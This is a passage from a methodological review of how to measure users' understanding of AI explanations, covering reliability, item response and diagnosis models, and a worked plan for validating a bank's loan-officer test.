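| People needed with each chart for an 80% chance of detecting the effect | about 6 | about 17 |
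| Expected retest correlation without real change | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Because members of the uniform group differ so little, the effect is easier to detect among them, but the test ranks them badly. Researchers who choose tests because they show large group effects may therefore end up with tests unsuitable for assessing individuals. Screening can add to the problem. In the house price study, 336 people failed the screening questions and only the 160 who passed took part. They could all already read and use the explanations, so they probably differed less in understanding than ordinary users would.

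The paradox is often worse for scores that subtract one result from another, such as a user's score after an explanation minus their score before it. If the two tests have equal variances and equal reliability, and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the difference is:

reliability of difference = (reliability − r) / (1 − r)

If both tests have a reliability of 0.80 and the correlation r between the scores before and after is 0.60, the reliability of the gain is only 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. Subtracting the first score from the second removes stable differences in prior knowledge, which helps isolate what people learned, but it keeps the errors from both tests.

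A test that shows a large group effect can also rank individuals well. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, correct explanations raised average accuracy and also separated people who worked out the task from those who did not, which is why KR-21 was high in the group that received them. It is still unknown whether the same people would score well a week later.

### Separating change from error

To find out why scores change, a researcher can start with parallel forms, which are two tests with different files but the same content and difficulty. Because the files differ, users can't raise their second score by remembering individual answers. Half of the users take form A first and half take form B first, so that a slight difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for learning. If the bank also freezes the model and its explanations, the answer key stays the same.

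Different intervals between the two forms allow different influences to lower the correlation. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Interval between the forms | What can lower the correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Errors on particular files | 0.75 |
| Two days | The same errors, mood and tiredness, and a little learning or forgetting | 0.70 |
| One month | All of these, with more learning and forgetting | 0.50 |

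In this example, differences between days matter little. If the two-day figure is the test's reliability, users' true scores correlate at 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71, over the month. Most of the extra decline would then reflect real change, and adding more files to the test would not prevent it.

A researcher with three sittings can estimate reliability in another way. If the test is equally reliable each time, and users' later understanding depends on earlier understanding only through its most recent level, then:

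reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

If neighbouring sittings correlate at 0.60 and the first and third at 0.48, the reliability is (0.60 × 0.60)/0.48, or 0.75. The second assumption is doubtful when some users have a lasting advantage, such as years of experience in lending. Researchers can use more elaborate models to separate these lasting differences from temporary ones.

Interpreting a change in average scores between tests requires a comparison group. Suppose everyone studies the loan chart on the same day. A random half takes a test immediately and again after a month, averaging 15 and then 14 correct answers. The other half takes its only test after a month and averages 12. Without the early test, users would have lost about 3 points, so the early test seems to have prevented 2 points of that loss. A researcher who tested only the first group would have seen a 1-point drop and underestimated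 how much users forget without an early test.

For self-ratings, researchers can check for response shift by asking users at the second sitting to rate how well they had understood the model at the first. Suppose a user rated their understanding 6 at the first sitting and 4 at the second. If they now also rate their earlier understanding 4, their standards have probably changed. This check depends on memory, and people who expect to have improved may underrate their earlier understanding.

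Such studies need more people than the XEQ retest had. Lau and colleagues calculated that they needed 89 people to estimate an ICC of 0.80 with a confidence interval 0.15 wide. The right time between tests depends on how long someone will rely on the score. A laboratory that compares two charts in one afternoon can use a short gap. If the bank lets employees overrule the model for a year after one test, it needs to know how well they understand the model at the end of that year. It should not freeze the model between tests, because employees will have to deal with every update the bank makes during the year.

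## Evidence from statistical models of test scores

Most studies turn a user's answers into one number, by counting correct predictions or averaging ratings, and treat it as an amount of understanding. The equation of classical test theory (observed score = true score + error) fits any score, so the theory seems to permit this, but researchers who use it usually add assumptions about the attribute, the items and the people. Several of these assumptions are doubtful when the attribute is understanding of an explanation. Other statistical models relax them, though most need more data than a typical study collects.

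### What classical test theory assumes

Borsboom (2009), in *True scores*, quotes a 1969 remark by the psychologist Philip Levy: "Nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory". Data cannot contradict the theory because it defines the true score as a person's average over imagined repetitions of the test. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* therefore calls the definition operational.

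Researchers also decide what counts as a repetition, and Lee and Harris (2025) stress in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that no choice is right for every purpose. Suppose an employee takes the loan test on a Monday after sleeping badly. If the imagined repetitions all take place that Monday with new files, tiredness lowers the employee's true score, but if they can take place on any day that month, tiredness counts as error. Brennan (2004) concludes in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models* that every definition of a repetition has its own reliability coefficient.

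The theory needs even less than this. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, list ten things it does not need, including a single dimension, normal distributions and the definition of a true score as an average. It requires only that errors do not correlate with true scores. If the errors do not correlate with each other either, Cronbach's alpha cannot exceed the reliability. Under these conditions, a researcher could add up people's blood pressure, driving speed, arithmetic score and anxiety score, and alpha would still be a lower limit for the reliability of the total.

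Someone who says that understanding does not fit classical test theory must therefore mean that it does not fit one of the usual additions.

| Added assumption | What it allows | What strains it in explanation studies |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute is stable | Reading a retest correlation as reliability | Users learn and forget |
| The items reflect one dimension | Reading a total as the amount of one attribute | Predicting and explaining may be partly separate abilities |
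| The items are interchangeable | Generalising to other items | Cases differ in difficulty, and AI systems differ from each other |
| The items work the same way for everyone | Comparing groups of users | Experts can answer from what they already know |

Newer models can contain the same assumptions. For example, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) gives each student a single ability value and acknowledges that this treats ability as constant over the study period.

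### Understanding one system or many

A user may understand a loan model well and a medical model badly. A researcher can estimate how much this matters using generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory replaces the single error term of classical test theory with a separate variance for each source of inconsistency. It also uses the term "universe score" instead of "true score" because, as *Beyond classical metrics* explains, the same observed score can represent many different sets of conditions.

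Suppose the same people answer items about several AI systems. The variance between people in general is 4, the variance from the combination of person and AI system is 6, and the residual variance of a single item is 10. With S systems and I items on each, the reliability of a claim about general ability to understand AI systems is:

coefficient = Var(person) / (Var(person) + Var(person × system)/S + Var(residual)/(S × I))

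| Design | Claim | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items on one system | General ability | 4/(4 + 6 + 1) | 0.36 |
| 40 items on one system | General ability | 4/(4 + 6 + 0.25) | 0.39 |
| 10 items on each of four systems | General ability | 4/(4 + 1.5 + 0.25) | 0.70 |
| 10 items on one system | Understanding of that system | (4 + 6)/(4 + 6 + 1) | 0.91 |

Adding 30 items about the loan model does little to support a claim about how well a person understands explanations in general, because every answer still depends on how well that person happens to understand this particular model. Spreading the 40 items over four systems partly averages out these differences. With ten items per system, the researcher would need seven systems to reach a reliability of 0.80.

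Ten items are enough for a claim about the loan model alone, because the variance of 6 then counts as true-score variance. Cronbach's alpha for those ten items would also be about 0.91. A researcher who reported that alpha to support a claim about understanding AI in general would greatly overstate the reliability.

Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". His main example is a writing exam with a single essay topic, but a study with a single AI system has the same problem. Researchers can estimate only the sum of the two variances, 10, from its data, not how that sum divides into 4 and 6. An extra study, even a small one, in which the same people face at least two systems would help separate them. Testing more people would not help, and neither would further studies that each use a different single system, because each would again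 give only a sum.

Nobody seems to have estimated these variances for explanation understanding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores in educational tests of practical performance depend heavily on which tasks people get. *Transferable XAI* (2026) comes close to the necessary design, because its participants worked on two related prediction tasks. Explanations that linked the two tasks helped people recall the factors better than ordinary explanations did. This result compares group averages, but it suggests that the variance between systems depends partly on how researchers explain them.

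Explanations written by a language model add another source of variance. Even a frozen model can respond differently to the same input, so two users with the same question may read different explanations. Peh and colleagues, who study tests in which candidates work with an AI assistant, treat this randomness as a separate source of error. In ordinary test data, this error can't be separated from the residual, but researchers can estimate it by running the same input many times. Peh and colleagues also treat the test as a new form whenever the AI changes, and researchers must link the new form to the old one through shared items.

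### Lasting and temporary differences

Latent state-trait models deal with the assumption of stability. They divide a score into three parts:

score = lasting level + deviation on that day + error

A researcher can estimate how much of the variance in test scores is lasting, how much is specific to the day and how much is error by giving two parallel forms on each of at least two days. Suppose these variances are 5, 3 and 2. Two forms taken on the same day share both the lasting and the day-specific variance, so they correlate at (5 + 3)/10, or 0.80. Two forms taken on different days share only the lasting variance, so they correlate at 5/10, or 0.50. The researcher can then infer from the two correlations that 50% of the variance is lasting, 30% (0.80 − 0.50) is specific to the day and 20% (1 − 0.80) is error.

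The model suits understanding that varies around a steady level. If users are still learning, the researcher has to add a growth term, or the model will treat what they learned as a temporary deviation.

### Users who found the rule and users who did not

When an AI follows one simple rule, users may either find the rule or not, as the scores in Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves suggested. A latent class model describes this situation by assigning each user to one of a few unobserved groups, each with its own chance of answering an item correctly.

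By a rough calculation, two classes would fit the results of that experiment well. If people who found the rule classified 90% of the curves correctly and everyone else guessed, just under half of the group with fully correct explanations must have found the rule to produce the group's average of 69.0%. The model then predicts a standard deviation of 22 points and about 23 people with scores of at least 80%, compared with actual figures of 23.7 points and 23 people. A continuous scale on which people differ widely might fit as well, so the match does not prove that there were two classes.

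The choice of model affects what a score means. Suppose half of the users found the rule and answer 90% of items correctly, while the other half guess. The table gives the probability that a user with a particular score on 20 items found the rule.

| Correct answers out of 20 | Chance that the user found the rule |
|---|---|
| 13 | 3% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 15 | 68% |
| 16 | 95% |

A rise from 14 to 15 correct answers is strong evidence about the user, but a rise from 8 to 10 or from 18 to 20 provides almost no evidence. An average score doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every additional correct answer the same weight.

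Cognitive diagnosis models extend the idea to several skills. The researcher lists the skills and specifies which of them each item requires. If users either have or lack each of K skills, there are 2^K possible skill profiles. In the next table, the two skills are knowing how the loan model treats debt and knowing how it treats employment. Users judge ten files that depend on debt, ten that depend on employment and ten that require both skills. They get 90% right if they have all the skills a file requires, and 50% otherwise.

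| Skills | Debt files | Employment files | Files requiring both | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Debt only | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| Employment only | 5 | 9 | 5 | 19 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

Two users with 19 correct answers each may need quite different help, which can't be determined from the total. A diagnosis model estimates the probability that a user has each skill. *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision* (de la Torre, Sijtsma and Kreitchmann, 2026) describes a rule that credits a user with a skill if this probability is above 0.5, and a more cautious rule that leaves the user unclassified on that skill if the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6.

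*Explanation Navigator* (2026) suggests two skills that researchers could model in this way, reading what an explanation states and recognising what it leaves open. In the study, nine people were asked to extract information from AI explanations, including information that the explanations could not support. They generally read an explanation correctly when it stated the information explicitly. Recognising what it leaves open may be a separate skill. Similarly, Xuan and colleagues found no significant relation between the two halves of their comprehension test.

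The classes of users in such a model need not correspond to distinct kinds of real users. De la Torre and colleagues, for example, assume that proficiency is continuous and that a person masters a skill when their proficiency passes a threshold. For the curves, a sudden jump in understanding seems plausible, because a person either notices that a highlighted peak means class A or does not. But a user probably learns gradually how a loan model weighs ten factors.

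### The same item by different routes

Users can also reach the same answer in different ways. *Rules or Weights?* describes CoXAM, a computer model of a user that chooses between reasoning strategies by weighing the chance of a correct decision against speed. The paper evaluates the model on 27,600 trials by 340 participants.

Novices and experts are especially likely to differ, because experts can answer some items from prior knowledge. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) proposes that such differences in knowledge explain many of the inconsistent results in the field. It adds that most studies recruit non-experts and measure only how much users think they know.

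Comparing the two groups requires measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in both. For a rating item, the relation is:

rating = intercept + loading × understanding + error

Researchers fit this model to both groups and check whether the loadings and intercepts are the same. If the loadings differ, the same gain in understanding raises the two groups' ratings by different amounts. If only the intercepts differ, a novice and an expert who understand equally well will still give different ratings on average.

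In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated explanations somewhat higher than experts did on Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale (p = 0.082), and experts were more critical of the level of detail and completeness. The novices may really have been more satisfied, but experts may also expect more of an explanation before they call it complete, which would lower their intercepts. Only a test of invariance could distinguish these possibilities.

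For items with right and wrong answers, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure compares members of two groups who have the same total score. Suppose that among users with 14 correct answers, 80% of experts and 60% of novices judged one loan file correctly. The odds of success are 4 to 1 for experts and 1.5 to 1 for novices, a ratio of about 2.7. The procedure combines these ratios across all total scores, and a combined ratio far from 1 means that the item works differently in the two groups.

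The procedure cannot detect an advantage that applies equally to every item. If lending experience helps equally on all the files, it also raises experts' total scores, so matching on the total hides the advantage. Researchers should therefore include files on which the model departs from normal lending practice. Experience then helps on some files and hurts on others, and the procedure can detect the difference.

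### Item response theory

Item response theory makes it unnecessary to treat items as interchangeable. It relates the chance of a correct answer to a person's ability (θ) and the properties of the item:

chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination (how sharply success rises with ability), and c is the success rate of people with very low ability. The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, sets c to zero and gives every item the same discrimination. Once all the items are on a common scale, researchers can compare users who judged different files and calculate how precise the test is at each level of ability.

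The standard versions of these models assume that a test measures a single ability and that, among people of equal ability, success on one item does not affect the chance of success on another. Several questions about the same loan applicant may violate the second assumption, so researchers may have to score them as one unit.

Approve-or-refuse items lose information to guessing, and the parameter c determines how much. Peh and colleagues show that when a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, the item keeps (1 − c)/(1 + c) of the information it would provide without guessing. They derived this for candidates who copy an AI's answer, but the same algebra applies to guessing. When c is 0.5, the item keeps one third of its information. Suppose abilities have a standard deviation of 1, and a user judges 20 files that match the user's ability in difficulty and have a discrimination of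 1. The standard error of the estimated ability is 0.45 without guessing and 0.77 with it. The researcher would need 60 files to bring it back to 0.45.

Low discrimination parameters can show that a test hardly measures any ability. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), a study of how people perceive AI-generated music, participants answered 34% of the questions correctly. The average discrimination was 0.016 for one type of item and 0.024 for another. At 0.016, a one-unit increase in ability raises the chance of a correct answer by at most 0.4 percentage points. The researchers sensibly switched to a method that did not depend on the model.

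Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, applied the one-parameter model to forward simulation. They recruited 200 people to predict whether an AI would classify a person's income as above $50,000. Participants predicted the AI's output for a set of cases without help, learned from explanations, and then predicted the same cases again. One group chose questions to ask a chatbot, while the other read all the explanations in a static report.

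The groups did not differ significantly before the explanations (p = 0.27), but afterwards the chatbot group scored higher (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen user from the other group about 65% of the time. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly.

The item response model probably contributed little to this result. Sijtsma and colleagues point out that in a one-parameter model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about a person's ability. If everyone judged the same cases, the model therefore ranks people the same way as a count of correct answers. The study compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only ranks. It averaged the results of 100 runs of the model, and the variation between runs came from the estimation procedure, not the users.

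Mindlin and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the cases separately for the first and last tests. This is reasonable because an explanation can make a surprising case much easier. But separate estimates put the two sets of scores on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not reliably measure what a user learned.

The exclusions are a bigger concern, since only 107 of the 200 participants remained in the analysis. The researchers added a random attribute, "Work Life Balance", that did not affect the AI's predictions, and removed people who used it to justify their final answers. Some of these people may have been inattentive, but others may have misunderstood the AI, which the study was meant to measure.

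Later work has moved towards freer conversation. Mindlin and Cimiano (2025) explore the range from static explanations to open chat in *Dialogue-Based XAI Approaches*. Fichtel and colleagues (2025) tested people before and after a language model explained a topic to them. They found that the dialogue could improve people's understanding, but that the model had limited ability to monitor that understanding.

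### Models with more than one dimension

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used item response theory to study what people believe about an AI's abilities. In the experiment, 203 crowdworkers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated how many questions an AI, or another person, had answered correctly. The researchers modelled these estimates as the perceived ability of the AI or person minus the perceived difficulty of the questions.

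A model with a separate perceived ability for each of four topics predicted participants' later estimates better than a model with one general ability. For estimates about the AI, it assigned about 10% more probability on average to the answers participants gave. Participants therefore noticed some strengths and weaknesses, but they expected an AI's abilities to be more alike across topics than a person's, even though the researchers had matched the AI and the person on performance in each topic.

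These beliefs concern how well an AI performs, not how it works, and the participants saw no explanations. The method could still help researchers study whether users know when an AI will be wrong. They could estimate the AI's real and perceived abilities for several types of case and compare the two.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested whether skill at working with an AI is distinct from skill at working alone. In the data they analysed, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. A statistical model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI fitted the answers clearly better than one with a single ability. The highest estimate of the correlation between the two abilities was 0.64.

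Another analysis used data from 1,621 people who worked alone or received fixed AI advice with explanations. Among those who received advice, the tendency to follow the AI varied at most nearly as much as the quality of people's own judgement. An accuracy score in such a study therefore reflects both. A user who always follows the advice will score well if the AI is usually right and badly if it is usually wrong, even if they understand it equally well in both cases. Researchers who treat accurate decisions as a sign of understanding should at least estimate the tendency to follow advice separately from the quality of judgement.

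### How much data the models need

Only 2,072 of the 11,008 answers in Riedl and Weidmann's main dataset came from people working alone, about three per person. These were enough to estimate how the two abilities relate across the population but far too few to rank individuals, and Riedl and Weidmann make no claim about any individual's rank.

Common rules of thumb are at least 100 people for a one-parameter model, several hundred if items also differ in discrimination, and around 1,000 if the model includes guessing. Diagnosis models can need more. Five skills give 32 possible profiles, so a sample of 107 would average about three people per profile.

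Tests of invariance need large samples of both groups. Suppose 80% of experts and 60% of matched novices answer one item correctly, and the researcher checks all 20 items on a test with a correction for multiple testing. The researcher would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few studies of explanations could recruit that many loan officers or doctors, so a small study that finds no violation of invariance is weak evidence that invariance holds.

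Small studies can still use simple scores. Sijtsma and colleagues review a proof that, under a wide range of one-dimensional item response models, people with more correct answers have higher ability on average. If everyone answers the same items and the researcher only needs to rank them, the number of correct answers is often good enough. Small studies can also contribute to larger analyses if researchers publish each person's answer to each item and use some of the same items as other studies.

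### Is understanding a quantity?

Most of these models place users on a numerical scale, which treats understanding as a quantity, like length. Since the 1990s, the psychologist Joel Michell has objected that psychologists assume this without testing it. Lengths can be ordered, and the differences between them can also be added, so one difference can be twice another. An attribute can have an order without having this structure. For example, a teacher may be able to rank essays by elegance, although no difference in elegance is exactly twice another.

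When researchers compare gains, the choice of scale can change which group appears to have improved more. Suppose a new chart raises novices' accuracy from 55% to 65% and experts' accuracy from 85% to 93%. Novices gained more in percentage points (10 versus 8), but experts gained about twice as much on the log-odds scale that item response models use (0.85 versus 0.42). Brennan notes that any transformation that preserved the order of abilities would work equally well for an item response model. The data alone therefore cannot show which group's understanding improved more.

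Michell treats the existence of a quantity as a testable hypothesis, using the theory of conjoint measurement that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. One of the theory's conditions would apply to the loan test as follows. Suppose users with medium understanding do at least as well on hard files as users with low understanding do on medium files. Suppose also that users with high understanding do at least as well on medium files as users with medium understanding do on easy ones. If performance depends on the sum of understanding and ease, users with high understanding must then do at least as well on hard files as users with low understanding do on easy ones. Clear violations would be evidence against the hypothesis that understanding is a quantity.

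Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that item response models already test the hypothesis, though only together with other assumptions. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, and data can contradict this. Michell answered that the model infers distances from random error. Without random error, each user would succeed on every file below a certain difficulty and fail on every file above it, so the data would show only an order. Removing error would then also remove the evidence that there was anything to measure, which would be strange.

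Another reply is that ranking people is enough for many purposes. The result that Sijtsma and colleagues review concerns only how people rank, and they argue that a score is ultimately justified by predicting events that matter in practice. Latent class models also avoid the objection, because a user either found the rule or did not, so there is no amount to measure.

In research on explanations, the objection affects some claims much more than others. To claim that one chart led to better understanding than another, a researcher only needs scores that rank people by understanding, as long as the better chart produces more high scorers at every cutoff. A claim that the chart helped novices more than experts depends on the scale used to measure their gains. Unless the result holds for both percentages and log-odds, the researcher should report each group's scores before and after the explanation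 and leave open which group gained more.

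## A worked plan for validating one test

Suppose the bank wants to test whether its loan officers understand the bar charts that explain its credit model. Officers study twelve of the model's past decisions, each with its chart, and then predict what the model will decide on 20 new files. They see no charts for the new files, because a row of long red bars would almost reveal the model's decision. Following Kane, the bank starts with the claim it wants to make and works out what could prove that claim wrong.

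### The claim and what would defeat it

The claim is that officers who score higher on the 20 files have learned more from the charts about how the model decides, and that they use this knowledge when they review its decisions at work. This claim rests on five inferences.

| Inference | Study | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers reach correct answers by using what the charts taught them | File review by 6 experts, think-aloud sessions with 12 officers | Officers give no reason related to the charts for more than half of their correct answers |
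| Scores depend on what the charts say | Pilot with 192 officers | Officers with charts do not score significantly higher than officers with empty explanations, or than officers with none |
| Scores reflect understanding and not trust | Main study with 200 officers | The correlation with another measure of understanding could plausibly be below 0.30, or is not significantly higher than the correlations with trust |
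| Differences between officers last and extend to new files | Retest of 100 officers after a month | The two sets of scores correlate below 0.50 |
| Officers use what they learned at work | Three months of work by the main-study officers | Scores do not predict how well officers tell the model's bad recommendations from its good ones |

The thresholds are judgements, and another researcher could defend different ones. But the bank has to set them before it collects data, or it will be tempted to treat any positive correlation as encouraging. The cheapest studies come first, so that the bank can reject a bad set of files before hundreds of officers have worked through it.

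### Choosing the files

The bank draws 60 files from its archive. Three people who built the model check its recorded decisions and note which factors settled each one. Three senior officers say what they would decide, without seeing the model's answer. The bank then picks ten of the model's approvals and ten of its refusals, so that the senior officers agree with the model on half of each. An officer who always answers "refuse" will get ten right, as will one who ignores the charts and judges exactly as the senior officers do.

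Disagreements are easiest to find where a model weighs factors in an unexpected order. For example, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) used a loan model in which the area of the property mattered more than the applicant's education. Selecting for disagreements makes them much more common in the test than in the archive, so a score of 80% does not mean that an officer would correctly predict 80% of ordinary decisions. The bank should report separate scores for files with and without disagreements, as well as the total score.

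The reviewers also consider what the test leaves out. According to *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a loan officer wants to know why a model recommends approving or refusing a particular person, and to compare that person with similar applicants. An officer could predict all 20 decisions without being able to explain a recommendation or compare applicants, so the claim does not mention these abilities.

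Twelve officers then think aloud as they work through the test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* recommends this method to find out what people have learned when they predict accurately but name the wrong rule. The table's limit of one half allows for lucky guesses. If officers average 70% and guess whenever they don't know, they know 40% of the answers and guess another 30% correctly, so guesses make up about 43% of their correct answers.

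### The pilot

The pilot has three groups of 64 officers, who all see the same twelve past decisions. One group also gets the charts, another gets an empty explanation such as "the model considered the applicant's details", and the third gets no explanation. The third group must still see the decisions because people can learn a lot about a model from examples alone. In its loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) included a similar group that saw the AI's prediction but no explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* had no such group, so it could not show whether its worst heatmaps misled people or taught them nothing.

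That experiment is still useful for planning. Its researchers assumed that accuracy would have a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points, but it was 23.7 in the group with fully correct explanations. If the standard deviation is 20 points and the true advantage over each comparison group is 10 points (two files), the bank has about an 80% chance of finding both differences in one-tailed tests with 64 officers per group, and about a 69% chance with 50.

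If the pilot fails and officers have a high average score without explanations, they can probably answer from the examples or from experience, so the bank needs different files. If it fails and all three groups average near 10, officers may be learning nothing from the charts, or the files may be too hard.

### The main study

The main study needs another measure of understanding and two measures of trust. The bank measures both constructs with the same two methods, following the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

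| | Decisions on files | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The 20 predictions | "How does the model decide?", scored against a list of its main rules |
| Trust | How often officers change their own decision to match the model's | "How far would you rely on this model, and why?", scored by two raters |

The behavioural measure of trust comes from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), in which people judged loan applications alone and could change their answers after seeing the AI's advice. Self-ratings of understanding would be quicker to collect than written answers, but they are too doubtful to serve as the standard for another test. As in *Rules or Weights?*, the bank could also ask officers to reverse a decision by changing one attribute. That task is easier to score than written answers, but it uses the same kind of file as the predictions, so agreement between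 the two would be less convincing.

The sample size depends on how precisely the bank needs to know the correlation between the predictions and the written answers. To find a 95% interval for a correlation r among N people, a researcher converts r to a scale on which the error is nearly normal, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), margin = 1.96 / √(N − 3)

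For a correlation of 0.50, z is 0.549. With 100 officers, the margin on the z scale is 0.199, which gives an interval for the correlation of 0.34 to 0.63. With 200, the margin is 0.140 and the interval is 0.39 to 0.60. The bank's rule requires the whole interval to lie above 0.30. If the true correlation is 0.50, a study with 200 officers has a 92% chance of meeting that requirement, compared with 66% with 100.

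Published guidance suggests similar or larger samples. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) concluded from simulations that samples should typically approach 250. A sample of 250 would narrow the bank's interval only slightly, to between 0.40 and 0.59. Correlations corrected for measurement error need more people, about 490 according to *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019). The bank should therefore apply its rule to the uncorrected correlation and treat any corrected figure as a rough estimate.

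### The retest and the check at work

A month later, 100 of these officers take a parallel form with 20 new files, while the bank keeps the model unchanged. The test's reliability limits how strongly scores from the two sittings can correlate. A reasonable planning figure for reliability is 0.67, the KR-21 estimate for the group with 85% correct explanations in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Even if no officer learned or forgot anything, the correlation would then be only about 0.67, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.77.

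The test would therefore probably fall short of a common standard, the intraclass correlation of at least 0.70 given in Richtlijnendatabase's *Updated criteria for good measurement properties*. The bank's lower limit of 0.50 is enough to show that differences between officers persist, but not to justify decisions about individuals.

To study decisions at work, the bank adds 50 archived applications to each officer's ordinary workload over three months, after telling the officers it will do so. An expert panel has already judged the model's recommendation wrong in ten of the 50. The bank can't rely on repayment records to identify these errors, because applicants the model refused never had the chance to repay.

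The bank scores each officer by taking the share of bad recommendations the officer overrules and subtracting the share of good ones. An officer who overrules eight of the ten bad recommendations and ten of the 40 good ones scores 0.80 − 0.25, or 0.55. An officer who overrules everything catches every error but scores zero, which is why the bank doesn't just count the errors caught. If this measure correlates with the test at 0.25, the bank has about an 87% chance of detecting the relation even if 50 of the 200 officers drop out. Officers with low test scores must be free to overrule the model during these months, or the bank will have nobody to compare the high scorers with.

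A failure here would defeat only the last inference, because officers can predict a decision without recognising it as a mistake.

### Comparing charts and certifying officers

How much of this plan the bank needs depends on how it will use the scores. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the *Standards*, notes that some types of evidence are especially critical in a given case and others are less useful. If the bank only wants to choose between two chart designs, it can skip the retest and the check at work, and tolerate an unreliable test.

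Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, shows why. Unreliability shrinks the standardised difference between two groups:

observed difference = true difference × √reliability

Researchers can make up for low reliability by testing more people. In Ellis's example, a study that needs 42 people with a perfectly reliable test can reach the same conclusion with 388 people if the reliability is 0.10. Suppose the better chart raises true scores by 0.60 standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.67, the observed difference is 0.49 standard deviations, and the bank needs about 66 officers per chart for an 80% chance of detecting it. Raising the reliability to 0.85 would reduce that only to about 53 per chart.

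Ellis also derives the most economical test length for comparing groups. If administering the current test takes up a share c of the cost per person, the best length is the current one multiplied by:

√((1 − reliability) / reliability × (1 − c) / c)

If the 20 files account for a fifth of the cost of including each officer, the bank gets the most statistical power for its money with 28 files. If they account for half, it should use 14 files and recruit more officers.

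Certifying that an individual officer understands the model is much more demanding, because extra officers do nothing to make one officer's score more precise. The bank needs more files, and it can estimate how many by solving the Spearman-Brown formula for test length:

new length = old length × (target × (1 − current)) / (current × (1 − target))

The bank needs 20 × (0.85 × 0.33)/(0.67 × 0.15), or about 56 files, to raise the reliability from 0.67 to 0.85. Published minimum reliabilities for important decisions about individuals vary. *A Simple Model to Determine the Efficient Duration of Exams* cites a Dutch committee's figure of 0.80, which would take 40 files. *What is the "Right" Test Length?* quotes the psychometrician Jum Nunnally's figure of 0.90, which would take 89.

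Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015), in *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, call such rules misguided because reliability describes a group, not the precision of one person's score. Calculating how often the test would wrongly pass or fail an officer is more informative. The next table does this for a pass mark of 80%, assuming for simplicity that an officer has the same chance of success on every file.

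| Officer's true accuracy | Correct verdict | Wrong verdicts with 20 files | Wrong verdicts with 56 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Fail | 24% | 6% |
| 75% | Fail | 41% | 22% |
| 85% | Pass | 17% | 13% |
| 90% | Pass | 4% | 1% |

Even a test with 56 files would wrongly pass more than a fifth of the officers whose true accuracy is 75%. Simulations of other tests give similar results. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) found that an exam with 20 five-option questions wrongly passed 45% of candidates just below the required level of knowledge. The exam would need 402 questions to classify such candidates correctly 95% of the time.

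*On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales* (Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, 2007) found that tests with 20 right-or-wrong items and a cutoff at the median would classify 70% to 82% of people correctly in at least nine of ten repetitions. By the Spearman-Brown formula, those tests had reliabilities of roughly 0.83 to 0.93. The loan test is less reliable, so it would classify fewer people this consistently.

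The bank can save time by giving the long test only to officers whose result is in doubt. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* describes a short test with a pass mark so high that few people pass wrongly, followed by another test for everyone who doesn't pass the first. With a pass mark of 19 out of 20, an officer with a true accuracy of 75% would pass the short test about 2% of the time.

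### What one small study can report

Most research teams can't recruit 400 loan officers. According to the website *psychometric sample size calculators*, many validation studies report no planned sample size and use data collected for another purpose. A small study can still be useful if its claims are no stronger than its precision allows.

Suppose a team tests 40 officers, 20 with each of two charts, and one group scores 10 points higher on average. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 23 points. The team can report this interval and how accurately officers predicted the model's decisions on files of this kind. It can't say that the charts work equally well, and it should not call the score a measure of understanding based on its own data alone. A correlation of 0.50 among all 40 officers would have an interval from 0.22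 to 0.70, which is too wide to show that the test measures understanding rather than trust.

Small samples are much better for finding faults in the files. If eight of twelve officers misread the same line of an application while thinking aloud, the team has found a problem that an average across 200 officers might have hidden.

### Whether validation costs too much

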